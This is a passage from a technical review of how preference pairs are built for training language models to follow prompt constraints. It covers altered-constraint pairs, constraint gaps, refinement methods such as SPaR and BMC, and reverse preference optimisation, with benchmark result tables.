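### Looser, tighter and incompatible constraints

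When MuSC removes a constraint, every answer that was acceptable before remains acceptable. For example, a notice that avoids the word "inconvenience" is acceptable whether or not the prompt bans that word. The pair therefore works only with the full prompt, and its preferred and rejected answers cannot swap roles as they did in the word-limit example.

Li and colleagues change constraints in more ways. In their method, Cross-Relational Preference Learning, the set of answers acceptable under the original prompt and the set acceptable under the altered one may partly overlap or have nothing in common, or one may contain the other. DeepSeek v3.1 extracts the hard constraints from a prompt, then writes an altered prompt for each constraint and each of these relationships, changing only that constraint.

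Suppose the original constraint is a limit of at most 80 words. The table lists the pairs that result from changing it in four ways. Li and colleagues spell out the pairs for partial overlap, and the others follow from the same rule. In each pair, the chosen answer must be acceptable under that pair's prompt, and the rejected answer must be acceptable only under the other prompt.

| Altered limit | Acceptable answers compared with the original's | Prompt in the pair | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
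|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 60 words | a smaller set inside it | altered | up to 60 words | 61–80 words |
| At most 100 words | a larger set around it | original | up to 80 words | 81–100 words |
| 60 to 100 words | partly overlapping | original | under 60 words | 81–100 words |
| | | original | 60–80 words | 81–100 words |
| | | altered | 81–100 words | under 60 words |
| | | altered | 60–80 words | under 60 words |
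| At least 100 words | nothing in common | original | up to 80 words | 100 words or more |
| | | altered | 100 words or more | up to 80 words |

A 70-word notice is rejected in the first row, chosen in the second, and chosen under both prompts in the partial-overlap case. No fixed preference for short or long notices fits all of these pairs, so the student has to respond to the numbers in the prompt and to whether they are a maximum or a minimum.

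Some constraints allow fewer variations. No natural change to "reply in English" produces a set of acceptable answers that partly overlaps the original set, so DeepSeek skips that case. To get a smaller set, it can keep the constraint and add another, such as using only lowercase letters. The method sorts answers into these sets using a checking program for each constraint, so it is limited to hard constraints. IOPO, an earlier method, also compares answers across two versions of a prompt, but according to Li and colleagues it covers only versions with no acceptable answers in common.

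### Results with equal amounts of data

In the equal-size comparison described earlier, Li and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on pairs from their own method, once with prompts from IFEval and once with prompts from IFBench's training set. The table shows whole-prompt accuracy, except in the last column, which averages whole-prompt and per-constraint accuracy over all four tests. The altered prompts are 200 variants that Li and colleagues made with the same method and kept for testing.

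| Pairs | IFEval | IFBench | Altered prompts | FollowBench | Average of both measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 26.5% | 42.5% | 50.9% | 52.8% |
| Rejection sampling | 75.7% | 24.8% | 51.0% | 46.2% | 53.4% |
| He and colleagues' corrected answers | 74.1% | 27.6% | 45.5% | 51.6% | 54.2% |
| AutoIF | 74.1% | 31.3% | 43.5% | 52.5% | 55.5% |
| Altered constraints, IFEval prompts | 90.7% | 32.0% | 56.5% | 55.4% | 62.4% |
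| Altered constraints, IFBench prompts | 82.2% | 34.9% | 54.0% | 57.5% | 60.9% |

Another table in the paper lists 84.1% instead of 74.1% on IFEval for both the corrected answers and AutoIF. This is probably a misprint, because whole-prompt accuracy would then be higher than the per-constraint accuracy of 81% to 82%, which happens nowhere else in the results.

The method's average of 62.4% is 6.9 points ahead of AutoIF, but about 90% of that lead comes from IFEval and the altered prompts, which are both close to the training data. Li and colleagues trained on the 433 IFEval prompts not held out for testing, so the student was trained on the same types of constraint, often in similar wording. Each of these prompts and its variants supplied almost 28 of the 12,000 training examples on average. The same generator produced the altered prompts for training and testing. On IFBench, where the constraint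 types are less familiar, the method and AutoIF scored about the same, with 32.0% and 31.3% on whole prompts and 34.6% and 35.2% on single constraints.

The version trained on IFBench's prompts is the better test of the idea. It scored 82.2% on IFEval without using IFEval's own prompts, 8 points more than AutoIF and 11 more than the untrained student, although the two training sets may share constraint types. It also scored 6.6 points more than the untrained student on FollowBench, which has many soft constraints, even though the checking programs covered only hard ones.

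Some of the other rows are better comparisons than others. The pairs from He and colleagues came from an older student and teacher, and would probably have done better with Qwen's own mistakes and DeepSeek's corrections. It is also unclear why their released data has 12,000 examples when their method should have produced only about 3,300 pairs. Rejection sampling is a closer comparison, but only its chosen answers came from DeepSeek, so the student could learn DeepSeek's style instead of the constraints. In Li and colleagues' own pairs, DeepSeek appears to have written both answers.

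Li and colleagues also found the advantage when they used KTO instead of DPO. KTO trains on single answers marked good or bad rather than on pairs. With KTO, altered constraints from IFEval averaged 59.0%, compared with 54.3% for AutoIF.

### Which alterations matter, and for which students

Leaving out any one of the four kinds of alteration lowered whole-prompt accuracy on IFEval. Accuracy was 90.7% with the full mixture, 85.9% without tighter versions, 84.7% without looser versions, 84.3% without partial overlap, and 82.9% without incompatible versions. Li and colleagues conclude that incompatible constraints contribute most, but the scores of the four reduced mixtures span only three points, or about three of the 108 prompts. The results therefore support using a variety of alterations more than they support any ranking.

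In a separate run that used only partial overlap, the student scored 81.3%. Leaving out any one of the four kinds of pair in that row of the table lowered the score to between 77.1% and 79.2%. Even answers acceptable under both prompts therefore seem to help, but the differences again amount to only a few prompts.

A breakdown by type of alteration shows how well the student handled changes to a familiar constraint. The breakdown appears to come from a different sample of altered prompts.

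| Pairs | Tighter or looser constraint | Partly overlapping | Incompatible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% and 58.8% | 50.0% | 51.2% |
| Rejection sampling | 57.5% and 60.0% | 55.0% | 62.5% |
| He and colleagues' corrected answers | 62.5% and 60.0% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| AutoIF | 51.2% and 57.5% | 50.0% | 51.2% |
| Altered constraints | 68.8% and 67.5% | 62.5% | 68.8% |

AutoIF improved the student on IFEval's original prompts but not on the altered ones, which suggests that some of its gain on the original prompts depended on their specific values or wording. Training on altered constraints raised the student's average over the four types of altered prompts by about 13 points, compared with 19.5 points on the original prompts. The trained student still failed about a third of the altered prompts, even though it had been trained on the same kinds of alterations.

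Stronger students gained less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at 80.6% on IFEval and reached 88.0% with altered IFEval prompts and 84.3% with AutoIF, a difference of four prompts. On IFBench, it scored 36.4% and 35.7% with the two methods. Qwen2.5-14B rose from 85.0% to 88.2% on IFEval. Qwen3-8B, the newest student, went from 89.4% to 89.1% on IFEval, but its IFBench score rose from 25.6% to 29.6%.

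## How different the two answers should be

Suppose a student's notice about the water meets four of the five constraints but breaks the fifth by using the word "inconvenience". A developer could pair it with a copy in which only that word has changed, or with a separately written notice that meets all five constraints. In both cases the chosen notice meets exactly one more constraint than the rejected one, but the separately written notice also differs in many other ways, such as its greeting and the advice it gives.

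The constraint gap is the number of constraints the chosen answer meets minus the number the rejected answer meets. The incidental difference is every other difference between the two texts. The evidence favours a large constraint gap but a small incidental difference, which is easy to miss because papers often discuss both as "contrast" or "margin".

### The gap in constraints met

The most thorough test of how many more constraints the better answer should meet comes from Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*. They defined 23 types of hard constraint that differ from IFEval's, such as capitalising every vowel or using exactly seven parentheses. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct then wrote about 48,000 prompts, each with four, five or six of these constraints. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model being trained, answered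 each prompt 64 times, and programs counted the constraints each answer met. The researchers could then pair answers by exact score, such as one that met four constraints with one that met only one.

They trained the student with DPO on pairs with different gaps, keeping the number of pairs and prompts the same for each type of training prompt. The table shows whole-prompt accuracy on IFEval, which was 71.7% before training.

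| Constraint gap | Four constraints, chosen meets all | Four constraints, chosen misses one | Five constraints, chosen meets all | Five constraints, chosen misses one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 79.2% | 79.0% | 76.3% | 76.6% |
| 2 | 77.4% | 78.7% | 74.1% | 74.6% |
| 1 | 74.1% | 74.6% | 72.4% | 72.8% |

Accuracy falls in every column as the gap between the two answers narrows. In the first column, raising the number of constraints the rejected answer meets from one to three removes about two thirds of the gain from training. This is likely because two separately written answers have many incidental differences, whatever their gap. When the gap shrinks from three constraints to one, the model has only one relevant difference to learn from among the incidental ones.

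The chosen answer hardly needs to be perfect. In five of the six comparisons, training on pairs whose chosen answer missed a constraint worked slightly better than training on pairs whose chosen answer met them all. This may be why the corrected answers described earlier made useful training data even though two thirds of them still missed something. But Kim and colleagues tested only chosen answers that missed at most one constraint, so their results do not show that poor chosen answers are harmless.

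Mixing different gaps sometimes helps. With four-constraint prompts and chosen answers that met all four, accuracy on IFEval was 78.5% when every rejected answer met one constraint, and 80.0% when some met two or three. A similar change with five-constraint prompts lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 78.5%. The four-constraint setup that scored 78.5% scored 79.5% elsewhere in the paper, so differences of about a point may be noise.

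The experiment also compares DPO with SFT more cleanly than the studies described earlier, because both methods used the same chosen answers, all written by the student. With four-constraint prompts and a mixture of gaps, SFT raised IFEval accuracy from 71.7% to 74.8%, and DPO raised it to 78.7%. On a harder test, with six IFEval-type constraints per prompt, the student scored 7.3% before training, 7.1% after SFT and 13.6% after DPO.

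### How many constraints a training prompt should have

Kim and colleagues found that students did better on a six-constraint test after training on prompts with four constraints than on prompts with six. With the number of pairs and the gap held fixed, students trained on four-constraint prompts scored 14.3% with a gap of three and 14.8% with a gap of two, while those trained on six-constraint prompts scored 12.3% and 12.9%. The researchers repeated the comparison with pairs built by tree search, a method described below. This time, students trained on four-constraint prompts scored 2.8 points higher with a gap of two, but there was practically no difference with a gap of three.

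Their explanation is that very difficult prompts overwhelm the student. Such prompts also yield fewer usable pairs, because the student rarely meets enough of the constraints. But the comparison is weakened by the fact that a gap of three covers three quarters of the constraints in a four-constraint prompt and only half in a six-constraint prompt. If the share of constraints matters rather than the number, some of the apparent effect of difficulty comes from the proportionally smaller gap.

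Kim and colleagues did not test prompts with fewer than four constraints, so their result does not contradict Pyatkin and colleagues' finding that training prompts should have more than three.

### Pairs in which little else changes

In *SPaR*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2024) try to reduce incidental differences between the two answers. Their example is a prompt for a story that must end with a particular sentence. Two independent attempts might retell *Little Red Riding Hood* and *Hansel and Gretel*. If only one has the right ending, training on the pair also teaches the student to prefer that fairy tale to the other.

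SPaR instead corrects the failed answer, using a copy of the student trained to judge and revise answers, called the refiner:

1. The student answers a prompt several times. The refiner judges each answer five times and takes the majority verdict.
2. For an answer that fails, the refiner writes several corrections and judges each one.
3. If none passes, it corrects the corrections, building a tree of versions until one passes or the search reaches its limit. The search examined about four versions on average.
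4. The original failure becomes the rejected answer and the successful correction becomes the chosen one.

The student then trains on about 5,000 such pairs with DPO and a small SFT term, while the refiner trains on its own judgements and successful corrections. This process runs three times. For the smaller students, GPT-4o-mini supplies the initial training data for both the student and the refiner.

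Tree search is worthwhile because a single correction often fails. In a test on 200 failed answers, GPT-4o accepted 69.5% of single corrections and 79.0% of corrections found by tree search. The refiner itself accepted 90.5% of the tree-search corrections, which suggests that some chosen answers in the training pairs still missed a constraint.

Two artificial tasks isolate the effect of incidental differences. In one, the model had to write a letter a given number of times, in upper or lower case. The rejected answers were always in lower case with the wrong count. When the chosen answers were in upper case, the model quickly learned to write capitals but learned to count less well than when both answers were in lower case. This setup is extreme because the capitals always appeared in the better answer. In the other task, which is closer to ordinary training data, the model had to write stories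 with a given first and last sentence, and the rejected story lacked one of them. Training worked when both answers told the same story, but when they told different stories, the model followed the instruction less often than before training.

The table shows SPaR's results with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In self-rewarding and meta-rewarding, the student judges its own independently sampled answers to make the pairs. IFEval scores are strict whole-prompt accuracy, and FollowBench scores are per-constraint accuracy.

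| Training | IFEval | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6% | 63.5% |
| SFT on the initial data | 73.4% | 66.8% |
| Self-rewarding | 74.1% | 67.0% |
| Meta-rewarding | 75.4% | 67.3% |
| SPaR, three rounds | 78.0% | 68.8% |

Leaving out the refinement lowered SPaR's scores by 2.6 points on IFEval, or about 14 prompts, and by 3.1 points on FollowBench. The gain from refinement is useful but modest, perhaps because independent answers from one model are already quite similar. Cheng and colleagues measured an average text similarity of 0.90 for their refined pairs and 0.85 for independently sampled ones.

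Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, developed a similar method called BMC, which starts from an ordinary preference pair. GPT-4 edits the rejected answer, using the chosen one as a guide and changing only what is wrong. The edited version becomes the new chosen answer, and the unedited version stays as the rejected answer.

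On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, these new pairs raised the length-adjusted win rate of a Llama-3-8B student from 16.0% with ordinary DPO to 20.6%, and that of a Mistral-7B student from 15.1% to 18.6%. The unadjusted win rates barely changed, from 14.8% to 14.4% for Llama and from 13.3% to 13.8% for Mistral. The answers became shorter, by about a quarter for Llama, so the students mostly learned to write equally good answers in fewer words. BMC also modifies the loss to give more weight to the tokens that differ between the two answers, especially those to which the student assigns low probability. With both changes, the length-adjusted win rates reached 22.4% for Llama and 20.8% for Mistral.

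Editing good answers into bad ones worked less well than the reverse. With the modified loss, Llama scored 18.9% instead of 22.4%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that language models are poor at imitating realistic mistakes. Another possible reason is that GPT-4 wrote the chosen answers when it edited bad answers into good ones, whereas in the other direction the chosen answers came from the original dataset, which was generated by models of varying quality.

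Moderately similar pairs can work better than the most similar ones. When the researchers sorted 60,000 original pairs into six groups by edit distance and trained a model on each, the win rate was 7.7% for the most similar group, 10.5% for the third and 7.9% for the most different. Edit distance counts both useful and incidental differences, and two nearly identical answers may also be nearly equal in quality. BMC's editing reduces the distance while preserving the difference in quality, and it raised the win rate for the most similar group to 10.8%.

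### Shared openings

Kim and colleagues varied both distances in the same experiment. They sampled independent answers and also used a tree search, in which the student writes an answer piece by piece. At each point it tries four continuations and completes each one several times, and programs score the results. A high-scoring and a low-scoring continuation of the same opening make a pair. Training then acts only on the text after that opening.

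Pairs with shared openings did better on IFEval in 19 of 24 comparisons, but only by about half a point on average. Kim and colleagues concluded that this is usually too little to justify the extra computation. Jiang and colleagues tried a simpler version, in which the student continues the opening of the chosen answer and the result becomes the rejected answer. This scored 15.2%, slightly lower than ordinary DPO's 16.0%. Unlike Kim's method, Jiang's version does not select continuations by the constraints they miss.

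The average effect of shared openings is small, but it varies with the constraint gap. The table shows how many points shared openings added at each gap, averaged over Kim's four comparisons that used training prompts with four or five constraints.

| Constraint gap | IFEval | Test with four constraints | Test with six constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.1 | +0.9 | 0.0 |
| 2 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +1.1 |
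| 1 | +1.5 | +3.2 | +2.0 |

Incidental differences between the chosen and rejected answers can obscure the training signal when the chosen answer meets only one more constraint, and removing some of them helps. They do little harm when the gap is three constraints. This pattern does not appear on IFEval when the training prompts have six constraints, but Kim and colleagues did not test a gap of one for those prompts.

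More data can also make up for a small gap, especially when the answers share an opening. In the comparison of gaps, a model trained on tree-search pairs in which one answer met four constraints and the other met three scored 75.7% on IFEval. In the comparison of shared openings, training on the same kind of pair gave 79.6%, apparently because that run used more pairs. This is about the same as the 79.5% for pairs with a gap of three. For independently sampled pairs with a gap of one, the score rose less between the two comparisons, from 74.1% to 76.7%.

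These results explain how SPaR can work well even though it isn't designed to make the constraint gap large. Its rejected answer may miss only one constraint, but the correction leaves most of the text unchanged. A pair might be even better if the rejected notice were too long, had four bullet points and contained "inconvenience", and the correction fixed all three faults while keeping everything else. This has a limit, because every repair changes some of the text, and cutting 30 words from a short notice changes a lot of it.

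### Small margins in general preference data

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 reach different conclusions about margins, but most measure the margin as a difference in overall ratings. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model rate answers from 0 to 9, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs with different margins. (They are not the He and colleagues who built pairs from corrected answers.) Margins of two or three points gave the highest average scores on general benchmarks. Scores were 1.3 points lower with a margin of one and 5.4 points lower with margins of four or more.

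This is weaker evidence against large gaps than it looks, because the answers came from 17 different models. A very low-rated answer probably came from a weak model and differed from the chosen one in style as well as quality. In Kim's experiment the same student wrote both answers, so a larger constraint gap did not bring in another model's style. *AIR* also found that training on pairs whose chosen answer was rated 8 or 9 gave scores 9.4 points higher than training on pairs whose chosen answer was rated 6 or lower. An answer rated that low is probably much worse than one that misses a single constraint out of four or five, so this does not contradict Kim's result.

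The minimum margin between the two answers had little effect in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026). As the minimum rose from one to five, the length-adjusted win rate stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%, while the number of pairs fell from 148,764 to 1,815. If about one eightieth of the data works nearly as well, each large-margin pair may be much more useful for training. But training on the full set may also have stopped helping long before the end.

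In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should keep small-margin pairs but train on them differently. They confirmed that DPO gives worse results as the rating margin shrinks. Their method, MixDPO, therefore uses DPO only for pairs with larger margins, then applies SFT to the chosen answers of the closest pairs, about 12% of the dataset. With Llama-3-8B, this raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.4% to 14.4%, but the win rate on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, fell from 20.4% to 16.6%.

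The benefit also depends on using SFT for very few pairs. When MixDPO used it for about half the dataset, the score on AlpacaEval 2 fell to 3.8%, almost the same as before preference training. A close rating often means the judge could not tell which answer was better, and SFT avoids relying on that uncertain order. With a constraint gap of one, however, the order can be certain even when the answers are very similar, as when a reliable program finds that one notice contains "inconvenience" and an otherwise identical notice does not. MixDPO's results are therefore no reason to give up DPO for such pairs.

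There is also a theoretical argument for small quality gaps. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) points out that DPO's gradient weight shrinks once the student clearly separates two answers, so the student may learn little from pairs with a large gap. But every pair starts with the same weight, however different its answers are. Easy pairs lose weight sooner, which could explain why adding some pairs with smaller gaps sometimes helped in Kim's experiment.

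*ξ-DPO* (2026) changes the loss so that pairs count for less once their separation passes a target. Data with small gaps needed a lower target than data with large gaps, and setting the target too high made the model repeat itself.

The most direct challenge to training on near misses comes from programming and mathematics. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 students with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using correct answers from stronger models as the chosen answers. They compared two sources of rejected answers, the student's own failures and those of smaller models. In programming, the smaller models' failures gave better results in all 18 combinations tested. A 14-billion-parameter student solved 63.3% of the test problems when the rejected answers came from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and 59.7% when they came from the original 14-billion-parameter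 model.

Cai and colleagues argue that a student's near misses resemble correct answers too closely for the student to learn much from them through DPO. They also found that rejected programs helped even when paired with the wrong problems, so part of the benefit did not come from the specific mistakes. But different models wrote the chosen and rejected answers independently, so none of these pairs was a minimal correction like SPaR's. They also recorded only whether a program failed, not how many requirements it missed. The smaller models' programs may have been more useful because they were further from correct, which would be another example of a larger gap helping.

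## What one verdict cannot say about several constraints

When the constraint gap is one, the chosen answer may fix a single fault in the rejected answer, or it may meet three constraints that the rejected answer failed and fail two that the rejected answer met. The pair carries the same label in both cases, and DPO trains on it the same way.

Suppose the building manager adds a sixth constraint to the water prompt, a phone number for questions, and two sampled notices compare as follows.

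| | Constraint | Chosen notice | Rejected notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | At most 80 words | met | missed |
| B | Exactly three bullet points | met | missed |
| C | No "inconvenience" | met | missed |
| D | Friendly tone | met | met |
| E | Simple enough for a ten-year-old | missed | met |
| F | A phone number for questions | missed | met |

The chosen notice meets four constraints and the rejected notice meets three, and DPO favours the chosen notice as a whole. This preference is right for constraints A, B and C, but training also favours the notice despite its lacking the simple language and phone number that the prompt asks for.

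Huang and colleagues, who devised reverse preference optimisation (RPO) to deal with this problem, use the same six-constraint pattern as an example. They also describe the opposite error. If one answer meets only A, B and C and another meets only D, E and F, their totals are equal. A developer who selects pairs by total would discard this pair, even though the answers differ on every constraint.

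*Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) points out that when several criteria rank answers differently, generally no single score reproduces all the rankings. Reducing them to one comparison therefore loses information about the trade-offs, and a better way of adding up the constraints would not fix this.

### How often two answers conflict

In a dominating pair, the chosen answer is at least as good as the rejected one on every constraint and better on at least one, so the label never favors the answer that does worse on a constraint. Such pairs become rarer as prompts get longer.

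Suppose two answers each meet every constraint with a probability of 80%, independently. On any one constraint, the first answer is better with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, the second is better with the same probability, and they tie with probability 0.68. The first answer is therefore at least as good on all *n* constraints with probability 0.84<sup>*n*</sup>. This includes the cases where the two tie on everything, which have probability 0.68<sup>*n*</sup> and don't count. Since either answer can be the better one, the share of dominating pairs among those that differ is

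$$\frac{2\,(0.84^n-0.68^n)}{1-0.68^n}$$

Suppose two responses to a prompt each meet each constraint independently with probability 0.8. Among pairs that differ on at least one constraint, the share in which one response meets every constraint the other meets, plus at least one more, is 64% with five constraints (0.546/0.855) and 31% with ten (0.308/0.979). The training prompts in *STAIF* have 7.8 constraints on average, and with eight the share is 42%.

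Developers who select by total leave out pairs with equal totals, which improves the odds. The table repeats the calculation for the remaining pairs, and its last two columns show how often the two answers differ on a given constraint, such as the word limit.

| Constraints | Dominating pairs | Chosen answer better on a given constraint | Chosen answer worse on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 32% | 4% |
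| 10 | 40% | 25% | 8% |

Under these assumptions, even with ten constraints, training pushes towards each constraint about three times as often as against it, so conflicting pairs weaken the signal but don't reverse it.

The problem is worse when constraints compete. Suppose that notices with a phone number and simple explanations usually exceed the 80-word limit. These notices meet two constraints and break one, so they win on the total in pair after pair, and training steadily teaches the model to exceed the limit. More data would not help, because the error is always in the same direction.

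Huang and colleagues measured how often sampling gives clean pairs. They drew five answers from Llama-3.1 8B for each of 5,000 prompts, then had GPT-4o-mini correct the best answer.

| Source of the chosen answer | Totals differ | Chosen answer not worse on any constraint | Chosen answer perfect, under five constraints | Chosen answer perfect, five or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 77% | 63% | 59% | 23% |
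| Sampling and correction | 100% | 88% | 81% | 28% |

The 63% is close to the 64% calculated above, but this is partly luck, since Llama meets about 72% of constraints and the pairs came from five samples instead of two. The other 37% of cases consist of 23% in which both answers had the same total and about 14% in which the chosen answer had the higher total but was worse on some constraint.

Choosing only answers that satisfied every constraint would remove the problem, because no rejected answer could do better on any of them. But such answers are scarce where conflicts are common. With five or more constraints, even correction by a stronger model raised the share of such answers only from 23% to 28%.

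### Training only on dominating pairs

The simplest remedy is to discard every pair in which each answer meets a constraint that the other misses. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) leave such answers unordered in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*. They call the underlying relation Pareto dominance, a term from economics.

Suppose the verifier checks three constraints. Notice 1 meets the first two, notice 2 meets only the third, and notice 3 meets only the first. Notice 1 dominates notice 3, but neither is comparable with notice 2. Ranking by the number of constraints met would also put notice 1 above notice 2, but the checks don't justify that preference.

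Yamashita and colleagues tried two ways of training on these relations. One applies the ordinary DPO loss to every dominating pair among a student's fresh answers. The other, POLPO, treats the answers to a prompt as a group and raises the combined probability of all complete rankings that agree with the known relations. In the example, these are the three rankings that put notice 1 above notice 3. With only one known relation, POLPO's loss is the same as DPO's.

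They trained Qwen3-4B on one part of the multi-constraint data that Pyatkin and colleagues released and tested it on another. The table shows whole-prompt accuracy by number of constraints, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1% | 29.9% | 18.5% | 7.4% | 3.7% | 27.1% |
| DPO on dominating pairs | 92.4% | 69.3% | 53.4% | 34.6% | 25.2% | 61.0% |
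| POLPO | 92.1% | 69.7% | 54.9% | 33.8% | 26.2% | 61.3% |

In this experiment, ordinary DPO does almost as well as the more elaborate loss. This shows that dominating pairs are enough for large gains, but not that conflicting pairs do harm, because the experiment did not include DPO on pairs selected by total score.

The closest thing to such an experiment is in programming, where each check is a test that a program passes or fails. Yamashita and colleagues compared POLPO using Pareto relations with POLPO using rankings by the share of tests passed, keeping everything else the same. On a set of short Python problems, a 0.6-billion-parameter student passed every test on 44.7% of problems with Pareto relations and 42.0% with rankings. For a 4-billion-parameter student, the figures were 67.9% and 67.4%. Results with the rankings varied by about 2 points between training runs, so perhaps only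 the smaller student's gain is real.

These problems have only three tests each, so there are few ways for the tests to conflict. The difference was clearer in an artificial task with 60 checks, in which a tiny model had to assemble a program that replaces multiples of two given numbers with words. The model was trained five times on each of three pairs of numbers. With Pareto relations, it reached a 90% chance of producing a fully correct program in all 15 runs. With ranking by share, it needed more samples for two of the pairs and did not reach 90% in two of the five runs for the third.

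Discarding conflicts means the student learns nothing from a group of answers with no dominating pair. The programming experiments used eight answers per prompt, which make 28 pairs. Under the assumptions above, about nine of these would be dominating even with ten constraints. But if the student never writes a notice that both fits the length limit and includes the phone number, there may be no dominating pairs, however many notices it writes.

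A related approach works for ordinary preference data, where the criteria are qualities such as helpfulness and honesty instead of constraints. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, found explicit conflicts between criteria in nearly 30% of the examples in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset. They derived a version of the DPO loss for κ criteria:

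$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(\kappa m+\delta)$$

Here *m* is the usual margin for a pair labelled by one criterion, and δ is the rejected answer's total lead over the chosen one on the other criteria. If the other criteria disagree with the label, δ is positive and the pair's gradient weight falls. If they agree, δ is negative and the weight rises. In practice, the researchers estimated δ with a small reward model for each criterion, then trained with plain DPO on only the pairs with the strongest agreement. Training on 30% of the data selected this way gave better results than training on all of it.

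### Reversing the constraints that the chosen answer missed

RPO keeps the conflicting answers and changes the prompt. For the chosen notice in the example, a language model reverses constraints E and F, so the prompt now requires language too difficult for a ten-year-old and forbids a phone number. The chosen notice meets all six constraints of the new prompt, while the rejected notice meets only D. The pair is now dominating, and its constraint gap has grown from one to five.

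The same two notices also give a second pair, in which A, B and C are reversed and the originally rejected notice is chosen. The prompt now asks for more than 80 words, any number of bullet points other than three, and the word "inconvenience". As with the word limits described earlier, always preferring the same notice would fit only one of the pairs.

The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(m'-\gamma g\big)$$

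where *m*′ is the DPO margin with both answers' probabilities calculated under the rewritten prompt, and *g* is the number of constraints on which the two answers differ. Huang and colleagues set γ to 0.05 and β to 0.1. With five differences, the subtracted term is 0.25, so the student has to separate the answers by another 2.5 log units to reach the same loss. The effect on the gradient weight is small at first, raising it from 0.50 to 0.56.

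They trained four student models on conversations that GPT-4o-mini generated by playing both a user and a chatbot with a list of constraints. All the answers in the pairs appear to come from Llama-3.1 8B, even in the pairs used to train the other students. The SysBench columns show whole-prompt accuracy, and the Multi-IF columns average strict and loose versions of both measures.

| Student | SysBench: before | DPO | RPO | Multi-IF: before | DPO | RPO |
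|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 55.9% | 66.7% | 71.3% | 66.6% | 66.7% | 69.2% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 68.1% | 75.1% | 81.8% | 75.6% | 75.9% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.6% | 63.1% | 67.2% | 63.2% | 63.1% | 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.2% | 79.2% | 81.0% | 75.2% | 76.1% | 78.4% |

RPO beat DPO in all eight comparisons, by 1.8 to 6.6 points on SysBench and 2.2 to 3.2 points on Multi-IF. The Multi-IF result is more informative because the benchmark's constraints are unlike those in the training conversations, and DPO barely changed the scores there.

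RPO also had four times as many pairs as DPO, because it can use any two answers that differ and uses each combination twice. To rule out an effect from the number of pairs, Huang and colleagues trained on smaller samples of the RPO pairs and drew more answers to create extra DPO pairs. The table gives Llama-3.1 8B's whole-prompt accuracy on SysBench.

| Number of pairs | DPO | RPO |
|---|---|---|
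| 5,000 | 66.7% | 70.9% |
| 15,000 | 67.6% | 69.8% |
| 20,000 | 66.8% | 71.3% |

RPO was ahead at every size, and extra pairs helped neither method much. Quantity therefore does not explain the advantage.

Reversal both removes conflicts and widens the gap, so it is hard to tell which produces the advantage. Without the γ*g* term, Llama-3.1 8B scored 69.8% instead of 71.3%, so about a third of its lead over DPO came from the term and the rest from the reversed prompts. Qwen2.5 7B scored 69.0% with a γ of 0.10, which worked better than 0.05. These differences are small, and Huang and colleagues compared the values of γ on the same benchmarks they used for the main results.

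Another experiment used RPO with 5,000 pairs at each of three gap sizes. Whole-prompt accuracy on SysBench was 67.7% with a gap of one, 70.3% with a gap of two and 69.9% with gaps of three or more. Huang and colleagues conclude that larger gaps are consistently better, which is true of their Multi-IF scores but not of their SysBench scores.

When two answers differ on only one constraint, there is no conflict between them, and reversal cannot widen the gap. On these pairs, RPO scored about the same as DPO's 66.7% to 67.6%. RPO's advantage appears only with larger gaps, which fits the earlier evidence that models learn little from a gap of one. These results do not show how much the conflicts themselves matter, which would require comparing conflicting and dominating pairs with the same gap.

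RPO did not reduce general ability. Llama-3.1 8B solved 88.1% of a set of school-level maths problems after RPO, compared with 87.5% before training and 84.3% after DPO. Its programming score hardly changed.

### Opposites that fail, and requests nobody made

RPO depends on constraints having clear opposites. Huang and colleagues checked 500 rewritten constraints by hand and judged 85.2% perfect, 4.0% slightly wrong but acceptable, and 8.4% unacceptable. The remaining 2.4%, such as "The target audience is high school girls," had no opposite.

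If about 11% of reversals are unusable and the errors are independent, a prompt with two reversed constraints has a 20% chance of containing at least one unusable reversal, and a prompt with three has a 29% chance. But many of these errors are less harmful than they look. For example, the rewriting model turned a rule that replies must end with an exclamation mark into one that they must end with a full stop. A chosen reply that ends with a question mark meets neither rule, so it is no longer perfect. But the rejected reply, which ends with an exclamation mark, doesn't meet the new rule either, so the two tie on this constraint and the pair is still dominating.

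Opposites that are too broad also tend to produce ties. The instructions for the rewriting model wrongly give "at most three" as the opposite of "at least three"; it should be "at most two". A rejected answer with exactly three items meets both versions, so under "at most three" it ties with a chosen answer that has two.

The dangerous errors are those where the new constraint is unrelated to the old one. In one case, the rewriting model replaced a requirement for a metaphor with one for a specific description. The rejected answer may well contain such a description when the chosen answer doesn't, and then the conflict returns.

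A more basic objection is that correct reversals often produce requests that no user would make. In one of the paper's examples, the original rule is that the chatbot should explain a topic clearly so that users understand how it will rate them. Under the reversed rule, the topic "must be vague" so that users do not understand how they will be rated. In another, a rule to encourage users who mention failed attempts becomes a rule to criticise them.

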